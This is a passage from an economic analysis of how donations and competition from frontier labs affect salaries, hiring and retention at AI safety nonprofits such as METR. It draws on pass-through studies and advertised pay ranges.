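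### Raises inside a single firm

All of this concerns whole fields competing for scarce people. A single employer that receives new money may also raise its staff's pay, even if it has no trouble hiring.

The Dutch government reduces the taxes of companies that employ R&D workers. The fraction of the wage that this scheme covered varied between firms and over time, and Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, used company data from 1997 to 2004 to estimate its effect on pay. They estimated that a 10% increase in the fraction, such as from 20% to 22%, raised R&D wages by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run (elasticities of 0.2 and 0.24).

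The share of the extra subsidy that goes to workers depends on how generous the scheme already was, so these numbers do not give a single pass-through rate. If the scheme covers 20 per cent of wages and the government raises this by a tenth, to 22 per cent, wages go up by 2 per cent and workers get almost all the extra subsidy. If it covers 40 per cent and goes up to 44 per cent, wages still go up by 2 per cent, but workers get only about half of the extra subsidy.

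The long-run effect is slightly larger than the short-run one, although a growing supply of researchers should make it smaller. This may be because companies take time to adjust pay. The method could also miss part of the effect. An earlier version of the study, *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2008), controlled for the business cycle, which can hide any raise that all Dutch researchers received at once.

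*Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* (Howell and Brown, 2020) has a stronger design. It looks at small energy firms that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants before knowing how many would win, so firms just above and just below the cut-off should have been much alike. Winners received a lump sum (in recent years $150,000, or about $22,000 per employee), and nobody checked how they spent it.

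People who already worked at the winning firms got a 16 per cent raise. Those hired in or after the year of the grant got nothing extra, although the firms did take on more staff. The average rise in earnings was only 2.9 per cent per employee, according to the published version, Howell and Brown (2023).

Howell and Brown think the firms gave raises to repay staff who had accepted low wages while money was short. The raises began in the quarter after the award, grew with an employee's years at the firm, and were larger at firms that had been paying below the market rate. They did not depend on how tight the labour market was. A scarcity of workers does not explain this pattern well. When Howell and Brown asked grant winners whether they repaid staff in this way, 56 per cent of the 99 who responded said yes and 21 per cent said no. Only a fifth of those asked took part.

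The raises added up to the amount of the grant after about four years by one estimate and nine by another. But the grant also increased the firms' revenue and employment, and some of the later raises presumably came out of the new revenue, so these estimates don't mean that the whole grant went into raises.

Research employers, too, may have to raise pay as they hire more people. Lehr estimates how inventors' pay at US-listed companies changes with the number of inventors a company employs, and argues that large companies limit their hiring because it pushes up pay.

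### What carries over to AI safety

| Source of extra money | Rough pass-through to pay | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US defence build-up, 1980–84 | 45–56% | How much new money reached each occupation |
| NIH doubling, 1998–2003 | 15–30% | Whether the rise in research costs was due to pay |
| Dutch R&D tax credit, 1997–2004 | No single figure | Share of wages the credit covered |
| US energy grants, 1995–2013 | Raises equal the whole grant in 4–9 years | The grants also made firms grow |

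Unlike defence physics, AI safety can recruit from a machine learning workforce many times its own size. Doubling the field would barely change demand for machine learning engineers, so it need not raise their pay elsewhere. Organisations can also hire abroad, as American biomedical laboratories did.

But leading a safety research project takes more than skill in machine learning. During the NIH doubling, the number of postdocs rose quickly while the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. This supports the earlier guess that donations would mostly add junior staff and raise pay for senior staff.

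The speed of growth also matters. The NIH budget took five years to double, whereas AI safety funding may have more than tripled in one year. Even engineers who could retrain in a year would be too late for this year's grants.

The predicted rise in pay depends heavily on the choice of precedent. If donors doubled the field's payroll, pay and staff numbers would both rise by 41 per cent with an elasticity of 1, which is close to the defence estimates. With an elasticity of 4.4, in line with the lower NIH figure, pay would rise by 14 per cent and staff numbers by 76 per cent.

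A reasonable guess for AI safety is a pass-through of 30 to 50 per cent in the first year or two, falling towards the NIH range if funding lasts long enough for people to retrain. It could be higher for senior researchers. Pass-through would be lower than this guess if organisations already have many suitable applicants waiting, and higher if frontier labs hire most of the people who retrain.

The energy grants suggest that some nonprofits will give raises even if they have such queues. Many AI safety organisations are small, and staff who joined when money was tight may have accepted low pay in the hope of raises later. If organisations never gave such raises, they would find it harder to recruit people at low pay the next time they were short of money, though a donor might see the raises as buying no extra research.

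AI safety's next donors hold shares in one AI company, Anthropic. If its share price fell, researchers who had just retrained could be in the same position as the postdocs of 2004, after the NIH doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a stabilisation payment to each grant, which universities would save to support researchers when funding levelled off. Some safety nonprofits already hold reserves that could be used in much the same way.

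## Have AI safety salaries risen because of donations?

Salaries at some AI safety nonprofits have risen since 2024, though by less than their job adverts suggest. Competition from frontier labs probably explains more of the rise than donations do. The two causes are hard to separate, because a nonprofit can raise pay in response to labs' higher offers only if donors give it the money.

### What METR pays

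METR puts a salary range in most of its job adverts, which makes its pay the easiest to track over time among the nonprofits. By May 2024 it was offering research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year. In March 2026 its advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000, and in August 2026 the top salary in its advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* was $503,000. On these figures, the maximum rose by 38 per cent in a little over two years.

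However, the three adverts are for different jobs. The 2024 advert was for machine learning researchers who design experiments. The March 2026 advert combined METR's openings for research scientists, research engineers and leaders of research streams. The August advert is for engineers who run tests on new models and explain the results to labs and regulators. Comparing more of METR's adverts makes the change in pay look less dramatic.

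| Job at METR | Date of the copy | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | May 2024 | $158,000–365,000 |
| Research engineer | May 2024 | $180,000–420,000 |
| Manager | May 2024 | $209,000–555,000 |
| Technical recruiter | November 2024 | $150,000–200,000 |
| Engineer or scientist | April 2025 | $158,000–276,000 |
| Senior engineer or scientist | November 2025 | $258,000–451,000 |
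| Researcher (combined role) | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| Cloud infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $286,000–429,000 |
| Evaluation engineer | August 2026 | $286,000–503,000 |
| Cyberforensics specialist | September 2026 | $402,000–579,000 |

METR's top pay has barely risen. In May 2024 METR offered up to $555,000 for a management job. The highest figure since then is a maximum of $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks, quoted by a critic of METR in *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026). That is 4 per cent higher, a smaller increase than the rise in American prices over the same period.

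The bottom of the range has risen much more, by 58 per cent, but METR may simply have stopped advertising for less experienced researchers, which would increase the lowest advertised salary without anyone getting a raise. In a copy of an advert from April 2025, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000 for an engineer or scientist. In November, the job site Rise listed a senior engineer or scientist role at about $258,000 to $451,000. The combined role advertised in March 2026 has almost exactly the same range as that senior role.

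The fairest comparison is probably between METR's research engineer of 2024 and its evaluation engineer of 2026. In 2024 METR wanted research engineers to run evaluations and improve the software for them, which is also most of the 2026 job. The top advertised salary rose about 20 per cent, from $420,000 to $503,000, or roughly 8 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. This comparison assumes that METR is looking for people of similar seniority, and an advertised range does not show where most staff fall within it.

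### What other nonprofits pay

METR is near the top of the nonprofit pay scale. When MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reviewed its own salaries, it collected the pay that safety and effective altruism nonprofits declared on their Form 990s for 2019 to 2023. The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000. MIRI spent a similar amount in 2024, about $175,000 in pay and benefits for each person it employed at some point in the year.

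The MATS data probably overstate what a typical researcher earned, because charities only have to name their leaders and best-paid staff. The data also include Coefficient Giving, which does not do safety research itself.

MATS found that organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR AI (another technical research nonprofit), paid different amounts for equivalent jobs. It guessed that the main reason was differences in funding and that inconsistent pay policies might be another.

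Pay can vary just as much within one organisation. MIRI reportedly pays its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, about $235,000. Neither donations nor lab offers obviously explain that gap.

Some groups have almost no payroll. *About us* describes a nonprofit that runs an online hub of AI safety resources on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The money pays for one full-time and one part-time employee, equivalent to 1.25 full-time staff, and for costs such as web hosting. Volunteers do the rest of the work. A full-time salary there can be at most about $80,000, less than a third of the lowest salary METR advertised for a researcher in March 2026.

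### What frontier labs pay for similar work

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks, does work much like METR's. A forum commenter put the team's starting pay at $310,000 to $460,000, with probably another $500,000 in equity. At the time, METR's senior researchers could earn up to $450,000, so METR nearly matched OpenAI on base salary but offered nothing comparable to the equity. Anthropic's base salaries of $400,000 and more also overlap with METR's range.

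METR's own descriptions of its pay fit this comparison. On its careers page, METR promises "Base salaries competitive with top AI labs", and it matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8 per cent of salary. The job feed of METR (2026) also includes a general application form, opened in January 2023, that describes pay as "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". METR may have changed its benchmark from ordinary technology companies to labs as labs became its main rivals, although both descriptions were still online in 2026.

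Safety nonprofits once compared themselves with employers that paid much less. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* said that entry-level research analysts at effective altruism organisations earned at least as much as research assistants at the Federal Reserve and leading Washington think tanks. Another commenter thought the pay gap with private companies was still large, particularly for senior staff who wanted to buy a house near San Francisco.

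### Did donations or frontier labs push pay up?

Salaries may have risen because donors gave nonprofits more money, which the nonprofits used to bid against one another for the same researchers. Or labs may have raised their offers, so that nonprofits had to raise theirs or lose staff. Pay would be higher in 2026 in either case, so deciding between the two explanations requires more detailed evidence.

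| | If donations drive pay | If frontier labs drive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Pay rises after donations rise | Pay rises after lab offers rise, even if donations are flat |
| Jobs that labs do not offer | Pay rises wherever donors give more | Pay rises little |
| Rich and poor nonprofits | The richer one pays more for the same job | Both pay about the same, or the poorer one loses staff |

The timing suggests that AI labs have done more than donations to raise salaries. METR was already offering engineers up to $420,000 in May 2024, before most of the recent growth in funding. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding then doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026, whereas the maximum salary for a comparable METR job rose by about a fifth. Donations could still push salaries up, because organisations take time to turn grants into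 job offers and Coefficient Giving made about a third of its 2026 commitments in August alone.

The 20 per cent rise also allows a rough estimate of pass-through. If the field's total payroll doubled between the two adverts and this caused the whole rise, the formula used earlier gives a supply elasticity of about 2.8 and a pass-through of 26 per cent. If payroll grew by only 50 per cent, the pass-through would be 45 per cent. Both figures are roughly consistent with the guess of 30 to 50 per cent based on other sciences. But if lab offers caused most of the rise, the pass-through from donations was well below both figures.

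Pay for jobs that labs do not offer is harder to judge. METR's *Technical Recruiter* advert, from late 2024, listed a top salary of $200,000, a little over half the research scientist's maximum. The same donors funded both jobs, so METR's wealth alone cannot explain the difference. The gap probably reflects what the two kinds of staff could earn elsewhere. That supports the idea that outside offers set pay levels, but without a later recruiter advert, the comparison does not show which salaries have risen.

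The online resource hub can't show whether donations or competition from labs raised salaries, because it has little money and no lab competes for its staff. A better test would be a well-funded organisation whose staff labs rarely want to hire. Grantmakers come close, since they have large budgets and labs have limited use for people who assess grant applications. If grantmakers' salaries have risen as fast as METR's, donations would be a more likely cause than competition from labs.

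Unequal pay between similar nonprofits is the best evidence that donations affect salaries. If lab offers alone set salaries, Redwood and FAR AI should have paid about the same for the same skills. They did not, and MATS's guess about funding would explain the difference. But a richer organisation might also hire better researchers under the same job title, which tax returns would not show.

Redwood's salaries could soon show more clearly whether donations raise pay. Redwood ran on its savings in 2024 and, by September 2026, on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reports. If its salaries now rise much faster than those at nonprofits without such a grant, offers from AI labs could not easily explain the difference, because all these nonprofits compete with the same labs for staff.

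Labs also seem to have been the largest source of demand for experienced safety researchers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in a forum discussion that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety immediately before joining. Barnes listed 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on safety elsewhere, most of them for several years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Barnes expected to be wrong about perhaps two of them.

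Another participant disputed the METR figure and named 14 employees who had been involved in AI safety for years. They mostly disagreed about whom to count. Barnes left out students, part-time contractors and people in policy or grantmaking, but the other participant thought some of those were more valuable to the field than technical researchers. On Barnes's count, METR's salaries mostly brought new people into full-time technical work, whereas on the wider count METR often hired people who would probably have worked on some other safety project.

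The most plausible explanation is that lab offers and donations have both raised salaries. The more labs offer, the more pay a researcher gives up by working at a nonprofit, and donations limit how much of that gap the nonprofit can close. METR's donors let it nearly match lab salaries, while poorer organisations rely on people who will accept less. If this explanation is right, a donation to METR may well fund a raise, but METR may be unable to hire without it.

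### The 2022 boom and the FTX collapse

Donations and lab pay usually rise together in an AI boom. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that even Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who first got rich outside AI, now have a lot of money invested in it. The end of 2022 was an exception. FTX, the company behind one of the field's newest large funders, went bankrupt in November. ChatGPT came out the same month and set off a rush to hire AI researchers.

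Before that, money had been plentiful for several years. According to 80,000 Hours' 2021 article on the growth of effective altruism, the money that donors had committed to the movement had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, while spending had grown by 21 per cent and the number of engaged people by 14 per cent. At those rates, committed money per person would have tripled over six years, but spending per person would have risen by only about 43 per cent. Only money that organisations spend can push up salaries, so the boom put much less pressure on pay than the growth in commitments suggested.

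By August 2022, falling share and cryptocurrency prices had halved the committed money. The FTX Future Fund then collapsed. One forum commenter estimated that total AI safety funding had been roughly flat for two years, while the number of researchers had grown by about 30 per cent a year.

On those numbers, the money available per researcher fell by about 41 per cent. If donations alone set pay, salaries should have fallen sharply too, but there is little sign that they did. The most common salary in the MATS data was about $178,000 in 2023, and METR advertised generous salaries in May 2024. Competition from labs would explain this, since their demand for researchers was rising while donations were not.

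This is a weak test, though, because without figures for the same jobs in 2022, it can't show whether pay rose, only that it did not collapse. Organisations also had reserves and multi-year grants to draw on, and employers avoid cutting salaries if they can. The shortage probably affected applicants more than existing staff, because organisations turned applicants away or gave them smaller grants.

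This should make donors worry about the next boom, which could leave organisations smaller than they were before it. Suppose the earlier nonprofit, with 20 researchers on $200,000 each, raises everyone to $240,000 after a run of good years. If donations then fall back to their old level, it can afford only 16 researchers at the new salary.

A crash in AI shares would differ from the FTX collapse because it would hurt both donors and labs. Nonprofits would have less money, but their researchers would also get fewer tempting offers from labs. One person Chen consulted thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the labs' value or revenue would fall by 80 per cent within two years. Another thought that losing the funding might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

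### Is the field short of people or money?

An organisation is talent-constrained if it has money but lacks suitable people to hire, and funding-constrained if it could hire suitable people but lacks the money to pay them. Donations are much more likely to go into raises at a talent-constrained organisation than at a funding-constrained one. People in AI safety have argued for a decade about which term describes the field.

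Jon Behar, who wrote the labour-market framework mentioned above, thought the argument lacked basic economics. Giving Compass summarises him as calling for a competitive labour market in effective altruism, based on supply and demand. In such a market, a shortage of people exists only at a particular salary. An employer that cannot fill a job at $100,000 may be paying too little, and might fill it at $150,000.

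In 2021, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours would have preferred, for many roles, an additional suitable person to an additional donor giving between $400,000 and $4 million a year. For leaders such as heads of research, the figure was typically over $3 million and often over $10 million. Readers asked why organisations didn't pay more if people were worth that much.

Todd replied that organisations generally already offer more when they think it will secure someone, so further raises would bring in few people for the money. He said salary had probably been a key factor in fewer than 20 per cent of decisions to join 80,000 Hours over another organisation. He also worried that paying an ordinary employee in London $200,000, more than most British charity chief executives earn, would harm the charity's reputation. A critic answered that economists would expect years of complaints about unfilled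 jobs if employers held pay down.

Both can be right. Todd's guess about doubling salaries, described earlier, implies an elasticity of about 0.14. At that elasticity, an employer that pays everyone equally and starts at $100,000 would spend about $814,000 a year to gain one more person. An employer that valued that person at $700,000 would therefore be right not to raise pay. This explains the lower part of Todd's range, but an employer that valued someone at $4 million should have been offering much more.

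The phrase "talent-constrained" had already misled job seekers. *The career and the community* (2019) describes talented people, many of them recent graduates, who thought it meant that jobs were waiting for them and became disillusioned when they could not get one. 80,000 Hours then began to describe a shortage of particular skills, such as the ability to do excellent AI safety research. *The career and the community* warns that people could misread this phrase too. *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)* also lists managers and mentors as being in short supply, which fits the limits on supervision described earlier.

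Money became scarce again after FTX collapsed. In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth claimed that funding had become the limit on grantmaking for alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His claim is believable because funding was flat while the number of researchers was growing. Someone discussing the claim pointed out that Todd had written during a funding surplus that had since ended. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds that a lack of funding can stop people already doing safety research from continuing.

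However, a project's failure to raise money does not prove that the field is short of it. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* describes a training programme that was running out of funds. One commenter thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had turned it down for a good reason. A defender of the camp replied that it tried to work without established mentors because they were scarce. If that worked, the camp was a cheap way around the shortage of mentors, but it ran short of money.

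### Why METR cannot hire enough people

In August 2026, Barnes said that METR, which had 35 staff, could raise the money to grow to many times its size but was held back by a lack of talent. Business Insider published the remarks, and 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) summarises them in Chinese. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said that a tenfold increase in the field's workforce would be very welcome.

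The shortage of experienced researchers predates the recent rise in donations. In an earlier recruitment post, METR said the main bottleneck in its work on AI systems that can do AI research was a lack of people with substantial machine learning research experience. More money has therefore not ended the shortage, although METR's might have been worse without it.

METR told applicants in March 2026 that it was open to paying very experienced and exceptional researchers "much higher" than its published maximum of $450,000. But matching the labs' equity as well as their salaries would be expensive. If OpenAI's equity is worth $500,000 a year to each researcher, paying the same amount in cash to METR's 35 staff would cost $17.5 million a year, more than METR's entire 2024 income of $13.6 million.

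METR does not accept money from labs or their staff, which makes this harder. It cannot take the gifts that Anthropic employees are about to make, and Anthropic is one of its main rivals for researchers. METR accepts free computing from AI companies, but that does not help with salaries.

Some people will take a pay cut to join a safety organisation. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the risks AI companies are creating prompted the move to METR. 金融界 reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks clear regulation would persuade more lab staff to follow. If he is right, regulation could bring METR more researchers without any change in pay.

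### Auditors and grassroots groups

Regulation would also increase demand for the same people. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes growing support in Washington and several states for having independent organisations audit AI companies. Illinois passed a fairly light requirement in July 2026. A stronger bill in Massachusetts would require annual audits of whether companies follow their own safety practices, plus an independent assessment of catastrophic risks about every four months.

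Too few people have the skills to do the auditing. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of them, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how companies govern themselves. Training more people may take longer than many supporters of the bills realise. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while independent organisations build up their staff.

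Money alone cannot produce experienced auditors by next year, so a donor who gave every auditing group a large grant now would probably raise auditors' pay more than their number. Grants for training would add more auditors, though not immediately. If the Massachusetts bill passes, auditors' pay could rise even without new donations, because auditing groups would have to compete with METR and the labs for people who can test models. Donors might then be blamed for another rise they had not caused.

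By contrast, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that groups organising the public around AI risk have received far less money than other parts of AI safety, whether they are ordinary charities or American nonprofits that can lobby more freely. Gates thinks some groups are so used to having little money that they no longer attempt ambitious work, and that new money would be useful within weeks.

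Gates previously founded a grassroots group, and the organisations wrote most of the descriptions in the post, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Barnes has less reason to exaggerate a shortage of talent, since telling donors that money is not the main problem is unlikely to help raise funds. The claim about grassroots groups is still plausible, because campaigns need organisers and event staff, whom frontier labs have little reason to hire, and volunteers already doing the work could take paid posts quickly.

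A donation to such a group should therefore mostly buy more work rather than raise pay, at least until the group has hired the good organisers who are already available. A METR researcher paid $350,000, the middle of the March 2026 range, would cost about $700,000 a year, using the rule of thumb that overheads double the cost of a salary. A $400,000 gift would pay for about seven months of that researcher's work, provided METR could find the person. The same gift could cover the online resource hub's whole budget for four years. Comparing salaries cannot show which use would do more good, because that depends on the value of the work.

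## Does higher pay keep researchers in nonprofit safety work?

A raise for existing staff can still lead to more research if it keeps some who would otherwise have left. Many safety researchers stay even though they could earn far more elsewhere, so the effect of a raise depends on why they accept less and how close they are to leaving.

### Why people accept lower pay

Economists usually explain low nonprofit pay by people's willingness to give up some income to do work that helps others. Preston (1989), in *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World*, built a model on this idea and compared white-collar wages in two national datasets. Managers and professionals earned about 20 per cent less at nonprofits than at companies, and clerical and sales staff about 5 per cent less. Preston warned that the gap might instead arise because nonprofits attract weaker workers, who would have earned less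 anywhere.

Following the same people from job to job avoids most of that problem. Johnston and Johnston (2020) did this in *Is Compassion a Good Career Move?*, using earnings and tax records for everyone working in Florida from 2003 to 2012. The records included 92,429 moves from companies to nonprofits and 66,928 in the other direction. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5 per cent less on average, but four-fifths of the gap came from differences between the workers. The same person earned only about 1 per cent less at a nonprofit.

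The nonprofit penalty varied widely around that average. It was 10 per cent at the 95th percentile of earnings and 13 per cent in legal aid, while people in the bottom quarter earned more at nonprofits than at companies. Similarly, *Compensation and Intrinsic Motivation in Nonprofit and For-Profit Organizations* (DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita, 2016) found that the wage gap between Californian nonprofits and companies grew with the skill a job required, although the nonprofits offered more training and benefits.

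Scientists are a closer comparison. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdocs and had several job offers at once. When he compared offers made to the same person, which removes differences in ability, the jobs that gave more room to do science paid less. This was also true among jobs outside universities. The discount appeared only when he compared each biologist's own offers, probably because the employers that let people do science also hired the best researchers, who could command high pay anywhere.

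So differences in ability made the discount look too big in Florida and hid it among the biologists. AI safety is probably closer to the biologists' case, since frontier labs and safety organisations try to hire many of the same people. The discount is also much larger in AI safety than in any of these studies. By the earlier pay estimates, a senior METR researcher might give up about half of what OpenAI would pay, mostly in equity.

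Some evidence suggests that people accept lower pay because they believe in the work. Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor* (2025) reports that when American states raised their minimum wages and nonprofits' labour costs rose, many chief executives took pay cuts. The cuts were larger for those whom the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. This pattern could reflect weak bargaining power as well as generosity, because a board may find it easier to cut the pay of someone it knows will not leave.

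### Is the pay discount a donation?

A researcher who turns down $950,000 a year at a lab to take $450,000 at a nonprofit is in effect donating $500,000 a year, which makes them one of the nonprofit's larger donors. Few people think of a pay cut as a donation. A commenter on *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* complained that someone who gives away 10 per cent of their income gets more praise than someone who takes a 20 per cent pay cut to do charitable work.

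Counting the pay that staff give up as a gift changes how nonprofits compare. If two nonprofits produce equally good research on $1 million of donations, but staff at the first also give up $500,000 in pay, the first uses $1.5 million of resources. It costs donors the same as the second only because its staff cover a third of the total, and it could quickly become more expensive if staff stopped accepting lower pay.

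Researchers accept some of the discount in return for things they want for themselves, such as interesting problems or the freedom to publish, so not all of it is a gift. Johnston and Johnston suggest that nonprofit jobs may also be less demanding, which would help explain why more people moved into them than out. Some of the discount may be closer to a loan, like the low wages that the small energy firms described earlier seem to have repaid after winning grants. A safety researcher who took a low salary in 2023 hoping for a raise later might well leave if the nonprofit became rich and paid no more.

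If the discount is a gift, a raise returns part of it. A researcher who would have stayed anyway now gives $475,000 a year instead of $500,000, and the donor who paid for the $25,000 raise gets no extra research, although the researcher may well deserve the money. The researcher could donate the raise back to the nonprofit, but would lose a little of it to payroll taxes. If the raise stops someone from leaving, however, it preserves the rest of the gift, and the extra $25,000 secures work that would cost $950,000 at lab prices.

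Rising pay at AI companies can draw away even a nonprofit researcher who wants nothing for themselves, because higher pay would let them donate more. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) models this choice for an altruistic worker, who can either take a regular job and donate more or take a lower-paid nonprofit job and help directly. Before tax, the $500,000 that the researcher in the example gives up would cover the full cost of another safety researcher on $250,000, including overheads. An Anthropic employee whose gifts the company matches could fund several. The researcher would still have reason to stay if they thought their own work was much better than the work their donations would fund.

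The pay people need also depends on their personal circumstances. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that some people needed much more pay than others even when they believed strongly in the mission, partly because of their career stage. A researcher who was happy on $150,000 at 25 may be just as committed at 35 but need $250,000, with two children and a mortgage.

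### How many departures must a raise prevent?

A nonprofit with 20 researchers who each earn $250,000 would spend an extra $500,000 a year to give them all a 10 per cent raise. To judge whether the raise is worthwhile, the nonprofit needs to know how much it costs to lose a researcher.

Suppose replacing a researcher costs $250,000, or one year's pay. That could include $25,000 for advertising and interviews, $100,000 of a manager's time for training, and $125,000 of lost work because the new person is half as productive in the first year. These are guesses, although the $100,000 matches the figure in the made-up 80,000 Hours example mentioned earlier. At that cost, the raise has to prevent two departures a year to pay for itself.

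| Cost of replacing one researcher | Departures the raise must prevent each year | As a share of the team |
|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 4 | 20% |
| $250,000 | 2 | 10% |
| $500,000 | 1 | 5% |
| $1,000,000 | 1 every two years | 2.5% |

The last column doesn't depend on team size. If a raise is a fraction r of pay, and replacing someone costs c years' pay, the yearly departure rate has to fall by r/c for the raise to pay for itself. For a 10% raise and a replacement cost of one year's pay, that is a fall of 10 percentage points.

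If replacing a researcher costs $250,000, the raise has to prevent at least two departures a year to pay for itself. A nonprofit that normally loses three of its 20 researchers a year would have to keep two of them, and one that normally loses only one could not recover the cost of the raise. Departures might more plausibly fall by a fifth, from 3 a year to 2.4. The nonprofit would then spend about $833,000 for each departure it prevented, more than three times the cost of a replacement.

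If $500,000 funds $25,000 raises for 20 researchers, and only three of them are likely to leave, $425,000 goes to people who would probably stay anyway. The raise may not keep the other three either. It is small next to a lab offer worth several hundred thousand dollars more, so it would sway only someone who was already close to indifferent between staying and leaving.

However, replacing a researcher can cost far more than a year's pay. If suitable people are so scarce that the new researcher demands $300,000 a year and stays for four years, the nonprofit pays another $200,000 on top of the original $250,000. The raise then needs to prevent only about 1.1 departures a year. Losing a research lead could plausibly cost $1 million or more if it ended a project or caused colleagues to resign too. Benjamin Todd's survey-era valuations of heads of research, at over $3 million, would justify large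 raises for a few people even if the chance of keeping them rose only slightly.

That suggests giving raises only where they are likely to affect whether someone stays. If the nonprofit could identify the three likely leavers and offer each an extra $100,000, it would spend at most $300,000, and keeping two of them would justify the expense. But the other 17 might then seek outside offers to get the same raise, and the nonprofit would have rewarded the staff who were most willing to leave. Raising pay for a whole grade, such as everyone who leads a research team, would cause less trouble than matching offers one at a time, though it would cost more.

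The nonprofit should also compare the raise with other uses of the money. As a rule of thumb, a researcher costs twice their salary, so $500,000 would pay for one more researcher on $250,000. The raise would therefore have to preserve at least as much research as that person would add. The raise looks better if the nonprofit cannot recruit anyone for the extra post.

Donors who care about the whole field should usually value keeping an organisation's staff less than the organisation itself does. If a researcher leaves one safety nonprofit for another, the first has to find a replacement, but the researcher's skills remain in the field. Even a move to a lab's safety team may be only a partial loss to the field, or a gain if the researcher does better work there.

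### Job security and exhaustion

Some people leave for reasons that a raise does little to address, such as exhaustion. An exhausted researcher may need fewer hours, a better manager or several months off.

Insecure funding may also be cheaper to fix than low pay. Suppose a researcher on $250,000 has a one-year contract, with a 20 per cent chance that the money runs out and six months without work if it does. The expected loss is $25,000, as much as the 10 per cent raise. A funder can remove that risk by committing to a second year in advance, which costs it little if it would probably have renewed the grant anyway. Researchers with families to support would probably value this security at more than $25,000, because six months without pay would harm them more than a slightly lower salary.

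A nonprofit could use its reserves to offer staff some of the same security. Redwood's reserves at the end of 2024 would have lasted about three times as long as METR's, so Redwood could have promised its staff much longer notice. Giving staff this security is a better reason for a donor to accept large reserves than a general preference for caution.

### Who has moved between labs and nonprofits

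The best-known moves between nonprofits and AI companies have gone in both directions. At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes almost seven years at Open Philanthropy on a team that researched when powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. Carlsmith eventually led that team. The job gave Carlsmith unusual freedom to think and room for independent writing. These benefits may make up for a large pay gap for years, but they did not keep Carlsmith permanently.

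*More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that Joe Benton and Josh Engels were leaving AI companies for independent safety research. Benton confirmed the move in a post on 11 September, two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team and shortly before joining METR. The post does not mention pay. Benton mainly argues that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and that governments are unlikely to restrain them until it can. Benton also describes colleagues who feel trapped because less careful people may replace them if they quit.

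Engels announced the other move, from Google DeepMind to METR, on X. According to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Engels enjoyed working at DeepMind but left after deciding that the risks from advanced AI had become too high. Engels had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Those refusals are the clearest example here of someone accepting a pay discount, because Engels had actual offers of better-paid jobs. METR's salary may still have mattered, since METR pays much more than most safety nonprofits and Engels might have refused to join for $150,000. Benton and Engels are also weak evidence about the typical researcher, because people who leave a lab on principle have more reason to publish a post about it than people who leave a nonprofit to buy a house.

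Factors other than nonprofit salaries could also affect how researchers move between labs and nonprofits. Labs attract researchers partly by offering access to their most advanced models, but IT之家 reports that Anthropic has promised to permanently give outside evaluators the same level of access as its own staff. If Anthropic keeps that promise, safety researchers will give up less by leaving, at no expense to donors. Anthropic's stock market listing could also help nonprofits. Once employees can sell their shares, some will be rich enough to work for a nonprofit salary for the rest of their careers. A 10 per cent raise would hardly matter to them, though it would matter more to colleagues who never worked at a lab and so have no shares to sell.

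Beth Barnes's list of 30 former safety researchers at Anthropic, described earlier, consisted mostly of people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which suggests that labs hire much of their experienced staff from one another. But the list doesn't show what fraction of nonprofit researchers leave each year. To estimate the effect of a raise, a nonprofit would need to record how many people resigned before and after it, where they went and what they earned there. Training programmes could do the same for alumni a few years after the programme, when their first grants and short contracts have run out.

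### When funders hire from the groups they fund

Funders, like labs, can outbid safety nonprofits for staff, and they may hire people away from the organisations they support. Seema Jayachandran, an economist at Princeton, raised this problem in a forum post about GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities.

In *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, Jayachandran argues that employees who earn more at GiveWell than they would in their next-best job may stay even when they think they could do more good elsewhere. Jayachandran calls this "job lock". High pay can still do good overall if it attracts people from companies, or if GiveWell makes better use of them than other charities would. It does harm when it keeps people away from charities that need them more.

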